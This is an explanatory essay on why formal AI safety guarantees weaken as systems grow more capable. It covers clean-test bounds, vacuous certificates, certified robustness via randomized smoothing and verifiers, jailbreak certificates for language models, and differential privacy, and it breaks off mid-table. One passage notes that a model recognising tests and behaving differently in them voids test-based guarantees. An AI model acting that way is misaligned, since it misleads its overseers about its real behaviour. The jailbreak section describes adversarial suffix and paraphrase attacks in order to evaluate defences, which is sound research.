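# Safety guarantees that weaken as AI systems become more capable

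## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and when is it vacuous?

A formal safety guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a bad outcome has at most a given probability or size. Researchers have proved such statements about many kinds of AI system. Some guarantee that no change below a certain size to a particular image will alter the label a classifier gives it. Others protect the people whose records were used in training, or limit how much more often an AI agent can cause harm than a trusted human would.

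A proof is appealing because it covers cases nobody has tried, but some guarantees are stronger than others. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) separates worst-case guarantees, which hold in even the most extreme scenario but are hard to obtain for large systems, from probabilistic ones, which can miss rare events. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, is among the strongest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says it gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but adds that the methods of mid-2025 could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

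Many of the theorems in this field guarantee less as the system becomes more useful, and some end up guaranteeing nothing, even though they remain true. Breaking a guarantee into its parts helps show why.

### The parts of a guarantee

A safety claim about a chatbot might be that, with 95% confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 of its conversations contains text that a certain filter flags as dangerous, provided its users behave like the testers.

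The property is what must not happen, here the appearance of flagged text. The bound is 1 in 1,000, together with the confidence attached to it. The assumptions include the proviso about users and several unstated conditions, such as that nobody updates the model after the test. The reference distribution is the known or trusted source of behaviour to which the guarantee compares the system. In this claim it is the chatbot's behaviour in the tested conversations. In other guarantees it may be how a careful human works, or the output of the same algorithm trained without one person's data. A worst-case proof over every possible input needs no reference distribution.

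People who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) make a similar distinction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, from a marginal one, that it is at least as safe as a comparator such as the previous version. The marginal claim is usually easier to support, but it doesn't show that the system is acceptably safe unless the comparator was.

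Assumptions carry more of the weight than a reader of the theorem might expect. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as robots and cars in which software controls physical equipment. They counted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They also separate two things that go by the same name. An abstract guarantee is true of a mathematical model and the data that went into it. An operational guarantee is true of the real machine in its real surroundings. The first yields the second only if the assumptions hold:

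abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee

Without assumptions that link the model to the real system, a proof applies only to the model. Li and colleagues found that papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks and often underspecified those about sensors and perception. These are the areas where a learned system is most likely to depart from its mathematical description.

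### What a clean run of tests certifies

The simplest guarantee with all four parts comes from testing a system and seeing no failures. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the harder a clean run is to believe. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

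(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without complications. With 10 tests, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same calculation to a language model that drafts a system design in a formal modelling language and corrects it until it passes a conformance check. All 604 cases ended without errors, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases from the same mixture of prompts and models.

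The 95% means that the method, if applied honestly many times, will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty. A developer who patches failures and reruns the same tests until they all pass has not applied it honestly, because the final run is no longer a fresh sample.

By this rule, 3,000 clean tests certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%. That may be enough for a laboratory instrument, but a consumer chatbot is used far more often. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), expected failures equal the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability per query. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each of them holds one conversation a week, a 0.1% failure rate means 1.2 million failures a week. Lowering the limit to one expected failure a week would take about 3.6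 billion clean tests.

The 1.2 million is an upper bound, and the true figure could be far lower. The same confusion occurs in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, so the stated frequency can be higher than the real one.

The formula also doesn't show that a system must be much more reliable than the certified limit to have a good chance of earning the certificate. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit of 0.1% gets through 3,000 tests without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing every test, its true rate has to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

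Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the failure rates of real models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems and took the majority vote of repeated answers. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI run at low reasoning effort, failed 0.0254% of the time, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614% of the time, or 2.4 times as often. The first would pass 3,000 random tests without a failure in about 47% of attempts and the second in about 16%, but after such a pass both would receive the same certified upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs with ordinary random sampling.

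They also found that failures cluster. On another problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one value in the question was the fraction 2/7. A test set that happened to leave out 2/7 would miss all of those failures, and 3/n would not reflect the omission. They reached the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs by learning where failures cluster, testing there more heavily, and correcting for the heavier testing.

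Another response is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They repeatedly sample answers to each test query, estimate the probability that it draws out the bad behaviour, and extend the trend in the highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to look, but they rely on an empirical regularity and do not guarantee anything. Like the rule of three, they also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

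### Three ways to be vacuous

A guarantee is vacuous when it rules out nothing of interest. This can happen through its number, its price or a false assumption.

The clearest case of a vacuous guarantee is a probability bound of 1, since no probability exceeds 1. A bound can reach 1 even when the limit for each step is low. Suppose a developer proves that an AI agent makes a serious error with probability at most 0.1% at each step. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the standard way to bound the probability of a serious error during a whole task is to add the limits for each step. At 1,000 steps, the total is 100%. If the developer can also show that the errors are independent, the limit falls to 63%, which is still bad but does rule something out. How close a bound is to being vacuous therefore depends partly on the proof's assumptions.

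A guarantee can also be vacuous because a system meets it by declining to do its job, which is harder to spot because the error rate looks excellent. A chatbot that refuses every request satisfies any limit on harmful answers, and a medical classifier that hands every scan to a doctor makes no wrong diagnoses. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, draws on a statistical literature that distinguishes two quantities: selective risk, the error rate among the cases a system accepts, and coverage, the share of cases it accepts. In the work Tan reviewed, researchers maximised or reported coverage but did not guarantee it jointly with selective risk. Tan's framework requires a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage, at a stated confidence. That seems the right remedy, because a low error rate alone doesn't show how many cases the system handles.

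A guarantee is vacuous by assumption when its proof is correct and its bound is informative, but its conditions do not hold. Li and colleagues give the example of assuming no distribution shift, meaning that the data a system meets in service follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. If a monitor calibrated on dry roads is used in snow, the guarantee no longer applies, although the certificate is unchanged. Exchangeability, the condition that shuffling earlier and later cases would not change their joint distribution, fails in the same way. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them also breaks the link between test results and behaviour in service. This is probably the most dangerous of the three kinds of vacuity, because it is harder to notice than a bound of 1, which any reader can see, or a chatbot that refuses everything, which any user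 can see.

A vacuous bound does not show that a system is unsafe, since an upper bound of 1 is compatible with a true risk of zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked small language models about dangerous or illegal acts, under a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its text). Plain sampling produced no harmful answers, yet the upper limits on the harm rate ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The limits were this high because the budget allowed few finished answers, only about 11 to 95, as the interval formula they used implies.

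Showing that harm is possible requires a positive lower bound on its probability. Nazeri and colleagues obtained one by searching the tree of possible continuations for branches that lead to harmful text and adding up their probabilities. This sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm. In one setting, they could prove that the true probability was at least 3 in 100 trillion, while sampling could prove only that it was at most 28.4%. Both bounds are correct, but a regulator would learn very little from either.

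A bound can also be tight and have little to do with safety. In several of these experiments, an answer counted as "harmful" if it contained one of three listed terms. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one of the terms was Scapy, a general-purpose tool for handling network traffic. The label therefore applied to an answer that began with a warning about the law and then mentioned Scapy among packages for network tasks. An answer with real instructions and none of the three terms would have counted as harmless. More computing power would narrow the interval, but it would not bring this definition of "harmful" any closer to what people mean by harm.

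Tan treats the gap between a formal specification and the real requirement as a separate problem in assurance. A checker may be sound, meaning that it accepts nothing that breaks the specification, even though the specification omits part of the requirement. An engineer's approval of the specification records a decision but does not prove that the specification captures the requirement. In Tan's trial on part of an aircraft wing, an AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The stress figures that followed looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same figures, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. Tan does not claim that the structure is safe on the basis of the 23 checks.

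### Measuring distance from a reference

When a guarantee compares a system with a reference distribution, the proof needs a measure of how far apart the two are. Three measures are common in the field, and several families of guarantee amount to a limit on one of them. An example with two outcomes, harm and no harm, is enough to define all three. Suppose a trusted human causes harm in 0.1% of tasks, and an AI system that takes over the work causes harm in 1%.

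| Outcome | Human (reference) | AI system | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.001 | 0.010 | 10 |
| No harm | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

The density ratio is how many times likelier an outcome is under the system than under the reference. It has one value for each outcome, and for harm it is 10. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken over the system's own outcomes:

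0.010 × ln 10 + 0.990 × ln 0.991 ≈ 0.014 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms; in bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms, the same quantity is 0.020. The result depends on direction, and averaging over the human's outcomes instead, with the ratio inverted, gives about 0.007 nats. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, here 0.010 − 0.001 = 0.009.

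The same change therefore measures 10, 0.014 or 0.009. Harm has become ten times as frequent, but two of the three measures stay close to zero because they give little weight to rare events. A guarantee that caps the density ratio at 10 limits the system's risk to ten times the human's, so if the human causes harm once in a million tasks, the system does so at most ten times in a million. A cap of 0.009 on total variation instead lets the system add up to 0.9 percentage points to the human's risk. For the same human, that gives a limit of just over 0.9%, which is about 900 times weaker. The density ratio gives stronger protection against rare disasters, but for the same reason it is harder to keep small.

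Kim and colleagues use two of these measures in their tests. To correct for testing some questions more heavily than others, they use a density ratio, weighting each observed failure by its question's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. They use total variation distance to measure how much failures cluster. A distance of zero would mean that failures were spread evenly over the values in a question, and for the most uneven part of a problem the distance was often around 0.9.

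### What "more capable" means

A system's capability is the range of tasks it does well, including long tasks and tasks unlike its training data. Systems can become more capable in several ways, and these can weaken different parts of a guarantee.

The rule of three still applies when a system becomes more accurate on familiar work, because the only information it uses about the model is its record of failures. A more accurate system may well be easier to certify this way. Other guarantees can weaken as accuracy improves, because when a system picks up finer differences between inputs, small changes to an input can also change its answer more easily.

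It may also take on longer tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can manage by how long a human would need for it, and found that this "time horizon" had grown exponentially. Longer tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong, and they are expensive to build and run as tests. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, the number that would take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR built the suite to measure ability, but if a safety test also had 31 such tasks, a flawless record on them would only put an upper limit of 9% on the failure rate, even if they were a fair sample of everything the system will go on to do.

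A guarantee's assumptions are weakest in situations unlike those in the system's tests, and wider use brings more of these situations. Adding a second and third AI checker may help less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Three checkers that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent, but 1% if they always made the same mistakes. Tan cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who observed that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

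Finally, a system may outperform the human whose behaviour it learned from, but only by sometimes acting differently. The more it gains by doing so, the further it tends to move from the reference distribution. If it uses a method that the human would never have used, the density ratio for that method and the KL divergence are both infinite. The new method may be excellent or disastrous, and we can't tell which from the human's record.

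## How large an attack can certified robustness rule out, and at what cost in accuracy?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier that recognised a dog in a photograph may report some other object after a change that a person wouldn't notice. The attacker searches for the small change that most favours a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Some researchers therefore turned to proofs of robustness.

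A robustness certificate gives each image a certified radius, and changes smaller than this cannot alter the classifier's answer. Two measures of a change's size are common. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so a change of one grey level is 1/255.

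A certificate shows only that a classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius. Ordinary accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start with any image classifier, which they call the base classifier. To classify an image, they make many copies of it, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, and run the base classifier on all of them. The most common label is the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is the same for every image.

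The method works because the noise is much larger than the attack. When an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by much. The proof gives the exact limit on that change.

Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy "dog" with probability pA, and the attacker shifts the image by a distance s, measured in L2. The proof uses no other information about the base classifier, so it has to cover the worst classifier consistent with pA. For that classifier, the noisy images labelled "dog" have a total probability of pA before the shift and the lowest possible total after it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows which images these are. They are the ones with the lowest ratio of probability density after the shift to density before it, added in order of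 increasing ratio until their original probabilities total pA.

For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the density ratio depends only on how far a noisy image lies in the direction of the shift, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst-case set is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. This reduces a problem with thousands of dimensions to one. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image. After the shift it is nearer by s, and the probability of "dog" has fallen to

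Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ)

By the same argument, a runner-up label with original probability pB can rise at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ)

The answer can't change while the first probability is larger than the second. They become equal when s reaches the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If σ is 0.5 and the top two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, R is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information, because for any longer shift, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version changes its answer. Earlier proofs, one of which used inequalities from differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same noise.

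The formula does not depend on the size or design of the base classifier. In 2019 this made smoothing the only certified defence that worked on full-size images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### What a larger radius costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower limit estimated from samples. The best possible result is that all n noisy copies get the same label. The lower limit on pA is then 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the rule of three but with a failure probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05. For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label.

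Extra copies raise this ceiling very slowly. A million copies would lift it to about 4.35σ, and a radius of 5σ would take some 24 million. Certifying a single ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies already took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. In practice, a larger radius needs a larger σ, and more noise hides more of the picture. Their ImageNet results show the cost:

| Noise σ | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy of the same classifier |
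|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 1 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. That is about two thirds of a grey level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. A radius of 3 covers an even change of only about two grey levels. If the attacker concentrates the change instead, a radius of 1 covers a shift of about 8 grey levels in 1,000 values, or a shift from black to full brightness in one value.

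The classifier in use also differs from the one in the theorem. To answer quickly, it may vote with only 100 copies and abstain when the result is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier often abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong answer, but an abstention may also be dangerous in a car that has to decide whether to brake.

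### More pixels, more noise

Research on adversarial examples often lets the attacker change every pixel value by 8 grey levels. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 8 levels everywhere has an L2 size of 12.2. To certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, so the typical noise on each value would be more than three times the range from black to full brightness.

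Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give natural guarantees for other measures of attack size. For L∞, three papers from 2020 largely rule this out. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if noise has to work for every possible base classifier, shifting it by any permitted attack can change its distribution only slightly. The total variation distance between the original and shifted noise cannot exceed the lead over the runner-up at which the certificate starts to apply. This requires large noise, and for L∞ attacks its variance on 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to the number of values. For an attack of 8 grey levels on 150,528 values, with a required lead of 50 percentage points, their formula gives typical noise of at least 155 grey levels. If the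 certificate only has to apply when the lead is above 90 points, the minimum falls to about 39.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) assumed that the noise on each pixel value is independent and follows the same distribution. For a given σ and label probabilities, the largest L∞ radius that can be certified then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Dividing the L2 radius for Gaussian noise by √d already achieves this rate, so other noise of this type can improve little on it. They found that the L2 radius does not shrink with d in this way.

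*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest limit. Smoothing can't achieve useful certified accuracy against L∞ changes much larger than the order of 1/√d, even if the noise can vary in any way from one image to the next. The main assumption is that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise.

The practical effect of higher dimension depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues argue that images of higher resolution tolerate more noise before their content is lost. Photographing the same dog at twice the resolution quadruples d and halves the L∞ radius for a fixed σ. But averaging each block of four pixels would give back the old picture with half the noise, so σ can double, which restores the radius. Higher dimension therefore matters most for tasks that depend on fine detail, which averaging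 removes.

### Proofs that use the network's weights

All three limits apply to methods that treat the base classifier as a black box. A verifier instead examines the network's weights. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as showing that no input in a given set makes the network produce an unsafe output. For robustness, the set contains all images within the radius, and an output is unsafe if another label scores highest.

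The simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives each pixel a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and calculates layer by layer the range in which each neuron's value must lie. This is fast, and the ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons copy that pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers the excess width builds up until the final ranges allow a wrong label, and the proof fails even if the network is robust.

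Better verifiers bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so terms that depend on the same inputs can cancel. The bounds are still loose, mainly because of nonlinear neurons. A common type, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. If the range of possible inputs includes zero, either rule could apply. Branch-and-bound methods split the problem into two cases, one for each rule, and calculate tighter bounds in each. They drop any case already shown to be safe and split the rest at another neuron. Thirty undecided neurons could produce more than a billion cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks usually accept no false claims but fail to prove some true ones.

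*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this approach has come. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. Some of these properties allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. Parameter counts can mislead in either direction. One family of networks reached 67 million parameters but had just two inputs, so an attacker could change only two values.

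Vision transformers are a harder test and closer in design to today's language models. The two in the competition had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their ordinary accuracy was about 60% and 62% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. For a change of one grey level, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs in all 200. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with a known attack, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

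A verifier's proof can be false. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track, while the winner gave one. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so for inputs very close to a boundary, the network someone runs can give a different answer from the network that was certified.

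### How accurate are the best certified classifiers?

For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with current methods for making networks easier to certify. Two of them used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

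| Images | L∞ radius (grey levels) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

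Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as the state of the art in certified robustness. Moving from 2 grey levels to 8 lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 points, on pictures that a person would still recognise easily.

The two networks at 2 grey levels show how a guarantee can weaken as a system improves. The wide network is more accurate, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. If all of those were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the standard network. Its certificate would then be weaker because the proofs are harder to find.

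High ordinary accuracy alone doesn't protect a network from attack. The competition also included three classifiers for German traffic signs, two of which were right more than 95% of the time. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and the winning tool found successful attacks in 36 of them.

The strongest evidence that smoothing can sacrifice less accuracy comes from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, the same task that smoothing creates. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The certificate still holds because the proof allows any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together count as one. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that this combination certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019, using existing models and no special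 training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows their set-up, reports that the underlying classifier is 88.6% accurate on clean images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its base classifiers this way.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain what still goes wrong. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, which leaves

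cleaned image = original image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise)

The leftover error grows with σ, and in a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the cleaned copies differed more from the originals as σ rose. The classifier then has to label pictures unlike those it learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the noise patterns that confused it most, and report higher certified accuracy than any earlier method on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. Better generative models also help because, according to the formula, a more accurate estimate of the noise leaves less error at the same σ.

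Some of the accuracy loss clearly comes from present methods. No classifier can certify two differently labelled images both beyond half the distance between them, but a change of two thirds of a grey level never turns an image of a dog into one of a cat. People lose no accuracy to such changes, so the task itself doesn't force a classifier to lose any. The 22-point gain at a fixed radius supports this view, although current methods can still raise certified accuracy at the expense of ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports this effect from taking five votes instead of one.

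At larger radii, smoothing probably loses some accuracy that no denoiser can recover. Certifying against an attack of 8 grey levels requires noise with σ at 3.2. Averaging the image in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels would bring the noise down to about 0.2, but would leave roughly a 14 × 14 thumbnail with visible grain. A good denoiser could do somewhat better by using what it has learned about photographs. The result might well be enough to tell a dog from a lorry, but two similar breeds of dog would be much harder to tell apart. The accuracy is lost on fine distinctions, which are a large part of what makes a more capable classifier better. Verifiers avoid this loss because they do not add noise, but they have yet to handle large modern networks.

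### Certificates for language models

An attack on a chatbot is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Gaussian noise can't be applied to prompts because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, text consists of separate symbols, with no small continuous step from one word to the next. In certificates for prompts, the size of an attack is therefore measured by the number of edits.

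*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls SmoothLLM the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM targets attacks that add a string of characters, found by computer search, to a harmful request. These strings tend to stop working when a few characters change, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, replaces some randomly chosen characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority. The formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change. The proof gives the probability that random replacements change at least k of the string's characters in at least half of the copies.

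The result depends heavily on k, the number of changed characters needed to break the attack. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, half of them the attack string, and the defence replaces 10 characters in each of 10 copies. If k is 2, each copy breaks the attack about 99% of the time, and the vote is almost always correct. If k is 5, each copy breaks it 63% of the time, and the vote is correct 87% of the time. If k is 8, each copy breaks it only 5% of the time, and the defence holds in fewer than one case in 10,000. Replacing more characters would help, but it would also garble honest prompts, and every answer already takes ten runs of the model.

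Nobody can observe k for an attack that hasn't happened yet, so the certificate depends mostly on the assumption about k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces that assumption with a probabilistic one, under which some attacks may survive k changes, and estimates the probabilities from data. This makes the certificate more believable for attacks like those in the data. The paper also notes that multi-turn jailbreaks are a separate threat and can raise attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

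*Provable Defense Framework* instead deletes parts of the prompt at random. It keeps the developer's instructions fixed and varies only the user's query, which is sensible because the attacker controls only the query. Suppose a filter uses random deletion to check whether a 100-token query is harmful, taking a majority vote over many copies that each show 20 tokens. An attacker who replaces 3 tokens affects just under half of the copies, which is too few to flip a unanimous vote. Replacing 4 affects about 60%, so the certificate fails. As with images, certifying a larger radius requires hiding more of the input. To cover 12 replacements, each copy could show only 5 of the 100 tokens, and few harmful requests are recognisable from 5 scattered tokens.

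Rewording a request can replace nearly all of its tokens without changing what it asks for, and a certificate for 3 or even 12 edits does not cover the reworded prompt. A single edit can also reverse a request, for example by adding the word "not", and the model should then be free to change its answer. The number of edited tokens therefore doesn't show whether the meaning has changed, whereas a small L2 change to an image at least guarantees that a person would see the same picture. Greater capability probably makes this problem worse, because a more capable model understands more ways to phrase a request, including indirect ones, and each gives an attacker another option.

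Checking every prompt directly is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts. The paper also considers a global Lipschitz limit, which caps how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. It argues that such limits become more pessimistic as they compound from layer to layer, and that they prevent the sharp shifts of attention a model needs to carry out precise procedures. If so, global limits would directly conflict with capability, but the argument does not rule out proofs about narrower sets of prompts.

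Proofs about real language models remain partial. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two of the twelve layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The certificates hold for small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. They concern which words the model attends to in those layers and don't limit what it writes.

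One problem set in the 2026 verification competition tries to cover rewording. Its designers took sentences in which users ask whether they are talking to a robot, or ask for medical advice, and generated variants with typos, swapped words and full paraphrases. A language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of a sentence. The task was to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right label everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not match any real sentence. A proof also has limits, because it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase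 can land outside the box.

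## How much privacy does a differential privacy budget buy once a model is useful?

Differential privacy limits how much one record in the training data can alter the trained model, much as a certified radius limits how much a small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. This protection matters because language models sometimes memorize passages of their training text and repeat them word for word, including names and phone numbers. Deleting obvious identifiers from the data is a weak defence. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, recalls that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census.

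Randomized response, a survey method from 1965, is the simplest example of a private algorithm. A researcher asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth, and if it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each answer has a 75% chance of being true, so a "yes" is three times as likely from a person whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no. Nobody can be sure of any one respondent's true answer, but the researcher can estimate the overall share of true yeses because the coins add a known amount of error.

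The general definition covers any algorithm M with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, the reference distribution is the output distribution of the same algorithm run on the data without the record. The density ratio is at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The privacy budget consists of ε and δ, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee. The guarantee is called pure when δ is zero, as in randomized response, where ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, and later processing of the output cannot weaken it.

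### What an attacker can still find out

Suppose an attacker has a trained model and wants to know whether Alice's record was in the training data. Any method of deciding has a false positive rate α, the chance of saying "yes" when her record was absent, and a true positive rate, the chance of saying "yes" when it was present. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, use a standard result for pure privacy:

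true positive rate ≤ the smaller of e^ε × α and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α)

The first limit comes from applying the definition to the outputs that make the attacker say "yes", and the second from applying it to the outputs that make the attacker say "no". At a false positive rate of 1%, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
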